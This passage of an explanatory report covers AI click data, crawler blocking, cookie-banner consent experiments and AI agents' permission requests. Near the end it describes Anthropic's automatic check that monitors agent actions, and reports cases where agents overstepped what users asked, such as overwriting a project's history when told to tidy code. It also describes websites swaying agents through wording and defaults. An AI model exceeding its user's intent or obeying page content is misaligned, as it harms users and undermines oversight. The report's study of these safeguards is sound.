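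Google started adding the click figures on 1 December, and Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reports that publishers everywhere can see them. Google says half of the sites its AI features show every day have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a number of sites and found that most did not. The AI features showed every site more often than before, but for most sites a smaller share of those appearances led to a click.

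The figures don't measure how many readers would have come without the summary, which is what small publishers most need to know. Google also adds a tag to the page's address when someone in the UK clicks through from an AI feature, but the tag stays in the link when people copy and share it (Southern, 2026, *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*). An owner who relies on tagged visits will therefore mistake some visits from shared links for visits from Google.

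The European Commission is asking whether this sort of opt-out gives publishers a real choice. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a questionnaire the Commission sent publishers in July 2026. The Commission asked whether they planned to use the opt-out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode. The last question matters because merging the features makes it harder to leave one and stay in the other, and the CMA didn't require separate controls.

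The investigation was still open at the end of October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishers' groups had just added evidence about the 22 July launch of AI Overviews in France. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### Do closed defaults protect the biggest developers?

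Small developers have the opposite worry, that a web closed by default would leave the market to companies that are already large. The argument is strong where access costs money. If a year's license for a news archive cost $10 million, a company with 100 million users would pay 10 cents per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $100 per user. Large companies would also keep the data they already have. If every site closed tomorrow, Google and Microsoft would still have their search indexes and the big AI developers would still have their training sets, while a newcomer would start with nothing.

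But the present open default favours Google. Site owners who refuse crawlers by name almost never refuse Googlebot, so Google gets pages for its AI features that OpenAI has to pay for or do without, and a start-up is worse off than both. The CMA said one reason for its order was to make competition between Google and its AI rivals fairer.

Refusing crawlers by name also affects Common Crawl, whose free archive lets a start-up or a university work with billions of pages without running a crawler. In Thunderbit's survey, site owners refused Common Crawl's crawler more often than any other, presumably because the largest AI companies use the archive too. Those companies can run their own crawlers, but many of the archive's smaller users can't.

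Newcomers do better when owners set rules by purpose, such as allowing search but not training, than when they permit particular companies, because a rule by purpose treats a new search engine the same as Google. Blocking training but allowing search by default would therefore protect incumbents much less than blocking everything by default, as long as each owner's rules apply to every company.

Some authorities are trying to help newcomers directly. In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data with competitors and to open its Android phone software to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). If the search data consists of records of what people search for and click on, a rival would still have to collect the pages itself. In Britain, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google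 to rank results by objective criteria, including in its AI features. The CMA also consulted on making it easier for people to choose another search service in *Google's general search services* (2026), and was still considering the responses in late October. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that a choice screen alone would move few people away from Google.

### Who keeps the list of approved bots

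A closed default gives power to whoever classifies programs. Cloudflare does this for more than a fifth of web domains. If it mistook a new search engine's crawler for a training crawler today, the engine would lose access to the roughly 17% of Cloudflare's sites that block training. If all Cloudflare's sites blocked unapproved bots by default, the engine would lose access to nearly all of them without any owner making a decision about it.

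Cloudflare's conditions for mixed-use crawlers are reasonable, but they can favor large companies. Writing the required reports on training costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google, and the start-up has far less money.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in which crawlers can be blocked, because website owners can only charge a crawler they can block. It told the CMA that separate Google crawlers would work better than opt-out controls. It may well be right, but separate crawlers would also have let it block Google's AI crawler for its customers. Under the CMA's order, it can only pass on their requests.

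Many small owners are still better off with Cloudflare, since it gives them a free defense that they couldn't build themselves. Three measures would limit its power without taking that defense away: letting crawlers sign their requests, publishing the tests for approval, and allowing appeals to someone outside the company. A regulator could require all three of any provider above a certain size.

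### When some owners find it harder to switch

In the example of 1,000 websites, crawlers cost 300 owners $50 each and earn the other 700 owners $5 each. If leaving the default costs everyone $10, the open default costs owners slightly less in total. But small parties usually find it harder to leave than large ones do. The average cost of leaving is $10 in every row below, and only the people who find it hard are different:

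| Who finds it hard to leave | Cost of leaving for the 300 who are harmed | Cost of leaving for the 700 who gain | Owners' loss, open default | Owners' loss, closed default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $10 | $10 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Owners who are harmed | $24 | $4 | $7,200 | $2,800 |
| Owners who gain | $3 | $13 | $900 | $3,500 |

The middle row resembles the situation of the professional artists in the earlier survey, who mostly wanted to keep AI crawlers out but had never heard of robots.txt. The bottom row resembles a web where the objectors are newspapers with technical staff and the people who would gain are small shops. An open default therefore works quite well for newspapers that refuse AI training, but it is much harsher on artists who want to protect their portfolios. A rule-maker who knows only how hard it is to opt out on average can easily choose the wrong default.

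The totals also don't show how the losses are divided among individuals. Under a closed default, no owner in the table loses more than $5, while in the middle row an open default costs each harmed owner $24. Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off owners would choose the closed default in the top row too, although it costs $500 more overall. But that argument leaves out the start-up that can't reach any of the 1,000 sites.

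### Which remedies help whom

Changing the default isn't the only way to help small parties, and the alternatives differ in whom they help:

| Remedy | Small publisher | Small developer or search engine | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free blocking tools | Useful if someone can install them | May lose access along with the large companies | Less traffic, but somebody has to maintain the tool |
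| Settings supplied by a host | Reach owners who would never edit a file | Depends on how the host classifies its crawler | Little use to projects that run their own servers |
| Duties on the largest firms only | Can refuse Google's AI features and stay in search | No new costs | No relief from other companies' crawlers |
| Collective bargaining | More leverage, and possibly payment | May face fees it can't afford | Little to gain if its work is already free to copy |

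Anubis, a free tool that the programmer Xe Iaso released in 2025, is popular with open-source projects. It makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can see the page. If the puzzle takes one second of computing, a person hardly notices, but a crawler fetching 10 million pages needs about 2,800 hours. At five cents an hour that comes to about $140, which won't stop a rich company. Anubis works mainly because many crawlers don't run the puzzle code, and their operators could change that. The puzzle also makes people with old phones wait longer and shuts out those who have turned off scripts in their browser.

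Duties that apply only to the largest firms have a great advantage over a general rule, because they avoid placing costs on start-ups. The separate treatment reflects a real difference, since a publisher can refuse a start-up's crawler with little loss but can't refuse Googlebot. Google complained that the CMA's order could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals, and the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, warned of two tiers of obligations. A better objection is that the duties do nothing about the many smaller companies whose crawlers overload volunteer projects.

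Collective bargaining deals with the problem of the ten council reports, because if all ten withdraw together, Google has none left to summarize. In August French daily newspapers complained jointly to their country's competition authority (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026), and their trade association wants the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). A legal right may not be enough by itself. EU law has let press publishers refuse or charge for the use of their work since 2019, but Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued to the CMA that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined this right. They proposed a mandatory licensing scheme instead. The CMA has said only that it will consider further measures if publishers still can't get fair terms.

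Small publishers would also have to watch how their group divides the money. Suppose Google pays $1 million to a group of one national paper with 9 million readers and 100 local papers with 10,000 readers each. If members are paid by audience, the national paper gets $900,000 and each local paper gets $1,000. A guaranteed minimum for every member would help the local papers, but the national paper might then do better by leaving the group and negotiating alone, because Google would notice its refusal most.

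## Consent fatigue, and who should answer the requests

A publishers' group can negotiate once for 101 newspapers, but most people have to answer each request for access themselves. Opt-in rules increase the number of requests, which can lead to consent fatigue, where people press whichever button makes the request go away. A careless click then counts as permission, which is hardly better than treating silence as permission.

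Cookie banners are the longest-running trial of repeated consent requests. EU law requires websites to get consent before storing or reading most cookies on a visitor's device, so Europeans have spent years answering the same question on one site after another. The best experiment on how people answer took place in the United States.

### An experiment with six banners

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, paid people $7.50 to install a Chrome extension that displayed its own cookie banners. The main analysis covers 563 people, who first visited 20 websites the researchers chose, ranging from Facebook to little-known ones, and then browsed as usual for a week. On each new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random. If the site had its own consent form, the extension tried to enter the person's answer there, so the choices had real consequences.

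The neutral banner had three buttons (settings, accept all, reject all) and an X that closed it:

| Response to the neutral banner | On the 20 chosen sites | In ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 65% | 61% |
| Rejected all cookies | 24% | 14% |
| Closed the banner | 8% | 22% |
| Accepted some cookies | 3% | 3% |

Another design, which hid "reject all" behind the settings menu, cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points (about three-quarters) on the chosen sites and by 9.4 points (about two-thirds) in ordinary browsing. About half of the lost refusals became full acceptances. In the other cases, people closed the banner or allowed some cookies through the settings. Farronato and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 78.5% of real banners did something similar, so website operators evidently know that hiding the button works.

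Button color and order mattered much less. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and graying out the other buttons had no detectable further effect. Hiding "accept all" had the largest effect, cutting acceptance by 43 points in ordinary browsing, but most of the people who no longer accepted closed the banner, and few rejected cookies.

The effect of closing a banner therefore matters a lot, and most participants didn't know what it was. About 52% thought closing it refused cookies and 22% thought it accepted them, while the rest were unsure or gave no clear answer. American websites usually treat a closed banner as acceptance. European regulators disagree with one another, with those in France and Luxembourg regarding inaction as a refusal and those in Italy and Sweden regarding it as indecision.

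### Did more banners make people careless?

The extension also varied how often banners appeared during the week of ordinary browsing. Some participants saw a banner at most every 10 minutes, so banners appeared on 53% of the sites they visited. Others saw one at most every 60 minutes, so banners appeared on 30%. The two groups made nearly the same choices. Acceptance was 0.9 points higher in the group that saw more banners, which could easily be chance.

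This is only weak evidence against consent fatigue. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 6-point fall in acceptance to an 8-point rise. Both groups had also just answered about 20 banners in a row, so the experiment compared people who saw many banners with people who saw slightly fewer. No group saw banners only occasionally.

Another result suggests fatigue. For every ten more sites a participant visited, the chance of closing a banner without choosing rose by 2.3 percentage points, after allowing for differences between people and times of day. Farronato and colleagues think participants were probably losing interest in the study. That may be right, though consent fatigue is itself more or less a loss of interest in the questions.

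Counting clicks is also a poor way to detect inattention, because people who are happy to share data and people who have stopped reading both press "accept all". When participants explained why they had accepted, 39% mentioned trust in the website, but 22% mentioned convenience, and one of them wrote that "It was just easier to do so". Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, wondered whether acceptance was so high because people feared that sites would work badly if they refused. A better test would include an occasional request that almost everyone should refuse, and Anthropic has since run such a test with AI agents.

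### What one choice would be worth

Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site showed a banner, that would take about six and a half minutes a week. At the average US wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth $3.89.

That figure is a little high for people who return to the same sites, because a site can remember their answer. If someone visits 26 of the 53 sites every week, and each of these asks again only every 17 weeks, they would see about 28.5 banners a week, at a cost of about $2.10. That is still a large cost for a question that most people answer the same way every time.

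Farronato and colleagues then used the choices to estimate how much different rules would be worth to users. They sorted people into three types: acceptors, who like sharing data; rejectors, who strongly dislike it; and discerners, who are more willing to pick individual settings. The weekly values below are only meaningful in comparison with one another:

| Rule | Average | Acceptors (45%) | Rejectors (18%) | Discerners (37%) |
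|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual US banner: "reject" hidden, closing means acceptance | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Usual EU banner: nothing hidden, closing means refusal | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
| Nothing hidden, closing means acceptance | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| The same, and users know what closing means | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

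Letting people choose once in the browser is worth about $3.70 more per user per week than the best cookie banner. Even people who would choose differently from site to site gain, although they give up that option. Most of the benefit comes from not being interrupted, since a browser that accepted all cookies for everyone would be worth $5.81 on average and one that refused them all would be worth $4.98. But automatic acceptance would leave people who reject cookies worse off, at $0.37 a week, than the usual EU banner does, so it matters that people can make the choice themselves.

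The dollar amounts are rough. Farronato and colleagues estimated hourly pay from household income, which overstates it for couples who both work. Halving the value of time would halve every amount in the table but leave the ranking the same. A more serious problem is that they inferred how much people value each choice partly from how rarely participants opened the settings menu to find a hidden button. If some participants didn't know the button was there, their not opening the menu was wrongly counted as impatience, and the estimates undervalue choosing site by site. However, 62% of participants said they would prefer a tool that answered every banner for them, and only 13% preferred to answer each one.

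The table also shows the result that sounds worst for opt-in rules. When nothing is hidden, users are better off on average if closing a banner counts as acceptance rather than refusal. The average gain is only seven cents a week, though. Each acceptor gains 26 cents and each discerner 35 cents, but each rejector loses $1.03, so refusal is the better default for protecting the people with the most to lose.

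The calculation behind that result may also contain a mistake. The paper's description of the model swaps the two beliefs about closing a banner, giving 52% as the share who thought it meant acceptance. This is probably just an error in the text, but if the calculation used the swapped shares, the seven-cent difference could disappear or change sign.

Farronato and colleagues counted only the welfare of the user who answers. They left out websites and advertisers, which gain when people share data, and other people whom the data may describe. Leaving out other people is tolerable for cookies, which mostly track the person who clicks. It would matter much more for an agent that reads email, because a user who grants access also gives up some of the privacy of the people they write to, such as a sister.

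### Europe's plan for a browser signal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something close to the table's last row in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Under a new Article 88b, websites would have to accept a machine-readable signal giving or refusing consent, and they could not keep asking people who had sent one. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, browser makers, except small and medium-sized firms, would have to let users send the signal. They would have had four years to do this, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

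A group of 19 privacy organizations, businesses and academics urged lawmakers to keep the article, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026). Google warned that the article could have a "potentially catastrophic effect on the user experience" and on services that rely on advertising. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb replied that the tracking industry was terrified of letting people simply say no. Google makes the Chrome browser and sells advertising, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its technical objections could still be right.

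The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the signal from its draft in June 2026, according to PPC Land. On 21 October it agreed on a negotiating position without the signal (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany and France had warned that the Commission's plan could harm the European economy (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

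The governments would keep banners but make them less frequent. People could refuse with one click, and a site could not ask them again for the same purpose for at least four months. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany wanted three. Websites would no longer need consent for six purposes, such as counting their own visitors anonymously.

The American experiment supports one-click refusal, because hiding the refusal option was by far the most effective trick that websites actually use. But the table suggests that a browser signal would be worth about $4.05 a week more to each user than the usual EU banner. An opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the gain at $4.60, but that compares the signal with the usual American banner. Neither figure accounts for websites that try to get around the signal. Jin points out that this happened after Apple introduced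 its tracking prompt, and suggests that sites might recognize people's devices in other ways or invent new pop-ups. A legal duty to obey the signal, like the one several US states attach to Global Privacy Control, would discourage this but not prevent it.

The signal could still return, because the European Parliament has yet to settle its position. It expects to do so in February 2027, and talks with the governments can begin only after that. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments and that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about how much data protection law should change. If the governments' version prevails, each country will have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law, so they are unlikely to apply everywhere before 2029.

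The same package covers AI training on personal data. The governments' text would let developers use the data without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest", and anyone the data describes could object. This opt-out rule spares people consent requests, but they would presumably have to object to each developer separately.

### How people answer an agent's requests

AI agents ask for permission far more often than most websites do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A programmer might answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

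Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless, since most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

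The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of fatigue than the cookie experiment, because every tester should have given the same answer. It isn't conclusive, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have taken more care with their own files.

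Even testers who had seen few requests caught only 17% of dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem. Asking less often might bring people back to that rate, but it wouldn't make them good at judging a line of code in the middle of other work.

People seem to look harder at some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of them probably want a different approach and aren't worried about danger, but they have evidently read the plan. A customer could similarly make a sensible decision about "find the delivery date in your email and tell the shop if the parcel is late", but would probably learn little from separate requests to open the inbox, run a search and read message 14.

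### Standing permissions and automatic checks

Many users have stopped answering requests one at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad in practice. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

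A standing permission covers a category of actions until the user withdraws it. It can work well if the user understands the category. The categories in the Claude Code rules often don't meet that condition, because permission to run Python programs sounds narrow but lets the agent do almost anything. "Access to email" has the same problem, since it may include reading, sending and deleting. The lamp customer would be safer with "read delivery notices from shops" and "spend up to $50 at shops I have used before", but the mail service or the agent's developer has to offer those categories.

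Good categories also help website owners. Once the lamp seller has chosen Cloudflare's settings for search, agents and training, those choices apply to new AI companies too, so the seller doesn't have to answer a new request from each one.

Anthropic's solution was an automatic check called auto mode. A separate AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, except for people who had already set a different default. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, although the published tests cover only Claude Code. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex,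 has a similar option called Auto-review.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between them may account for some of that gap, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. The gap in the controlled test is too large for either factor to explain fully.

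Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, of which five are dangerous. Suppose also that the user's standing permissions cover 900 of the harmless actions and two of the dangerous ones. With 7.34 seconds for each request and Anthropic's rates, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Requests the user answers | Time | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per action | 1,000 | About 2 hours | 0.7 of 5 |
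| Standing permission by category | 98 | 12 minutes | 0.5 of 5 |
| Automatic check | Few | Almost none | 4.5 of 5 |

The second row assumes that a user who sees fewer requests stops 17% of the dangerous ones. Standing permissions therefore save nearly all of the time spent answering requests and lose very little protection, mainly because individual requests provided so little. The automatic check would also block about four harmless actions, based on the 0.4% error rate Anthropic measured on its own employees' work.

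The check does less well when an action's safety depends on what the user meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the risky action but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the check treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

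A shopping agent could easily make the same mistake. A customer who writes "sort out the lamp delivery" hasn't agreed to let the agent cancel the order and buy from another shop. None of the code would look dangerous, and people would disagree about whether the agent had gone too far. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions personally when the stakes are high.

### Can an agent answer for its user?

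An automatic check decides what the user's own agent may do. An agent could also answer requests from other companies, such as cookie banners, permission screens and a shop's terms. Farronato and colleagues' extension did a simple version of this by passing people's answers on to websites' own forms. It only had to repeat a choice the person had made. An agent based on a language model would often have to guess, and the request's wording and layout could influence its guess.

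*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* reports that models react strongly to defaults in a prize game. If they react as strongly to defaults on consent forms, a website could get its preferred answer by preselecting it. But a prize game is quite different from a consent form, and a clear instruction from the user might outweigh the default.

Other tricks might fail on agents. Hiding a button behind a settings menu works so well on people because they need about four extra seconds to look there, but an agent can open the menu while taking almost none of its user's time. A good experiment would give several models a user's written preferences, show them each of the six banners many times and count how often their answers match what the user would have chosen. It should include choices that the written preferences don't cover, because a default could decide those.

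A million agents running the same model may all make the same mistake, and a company can try thousands of wordings on that model until it finds one that works. The people in the cookie experiment differed from one another much more than the websites did, so no single design worked on all of them.

One defense is to keep the company's wording away from whatever makes the decision. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so a page is unlikely to influence it. This works well when a request's purpose is clear. If a user has refused tracking for advertising, the agent needs to know that a banner is about advertising, and doesn't need to read the paragraph on how "relevant offers" improve the visit. The defense works less well when the details matter, as in a shop's returns policy.

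A shopping agent may answer a lamp shop's cookie banner impartially, but its developer benefits if the customer agrees to let the developer keep the screenshots. When a request benefits the developer, the answer should come from a setting or tool that the developer doesn't control. A browser signal could provide that answer, but the browser maker would then write the question, and the wording could sway the customer, as it did with Apple's tracking prompts.

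Some requests shouldn't go to an agent at all. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants that has to run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode. A mail service could similarly bar agents from agreeing to let their developers keep other people's messages.
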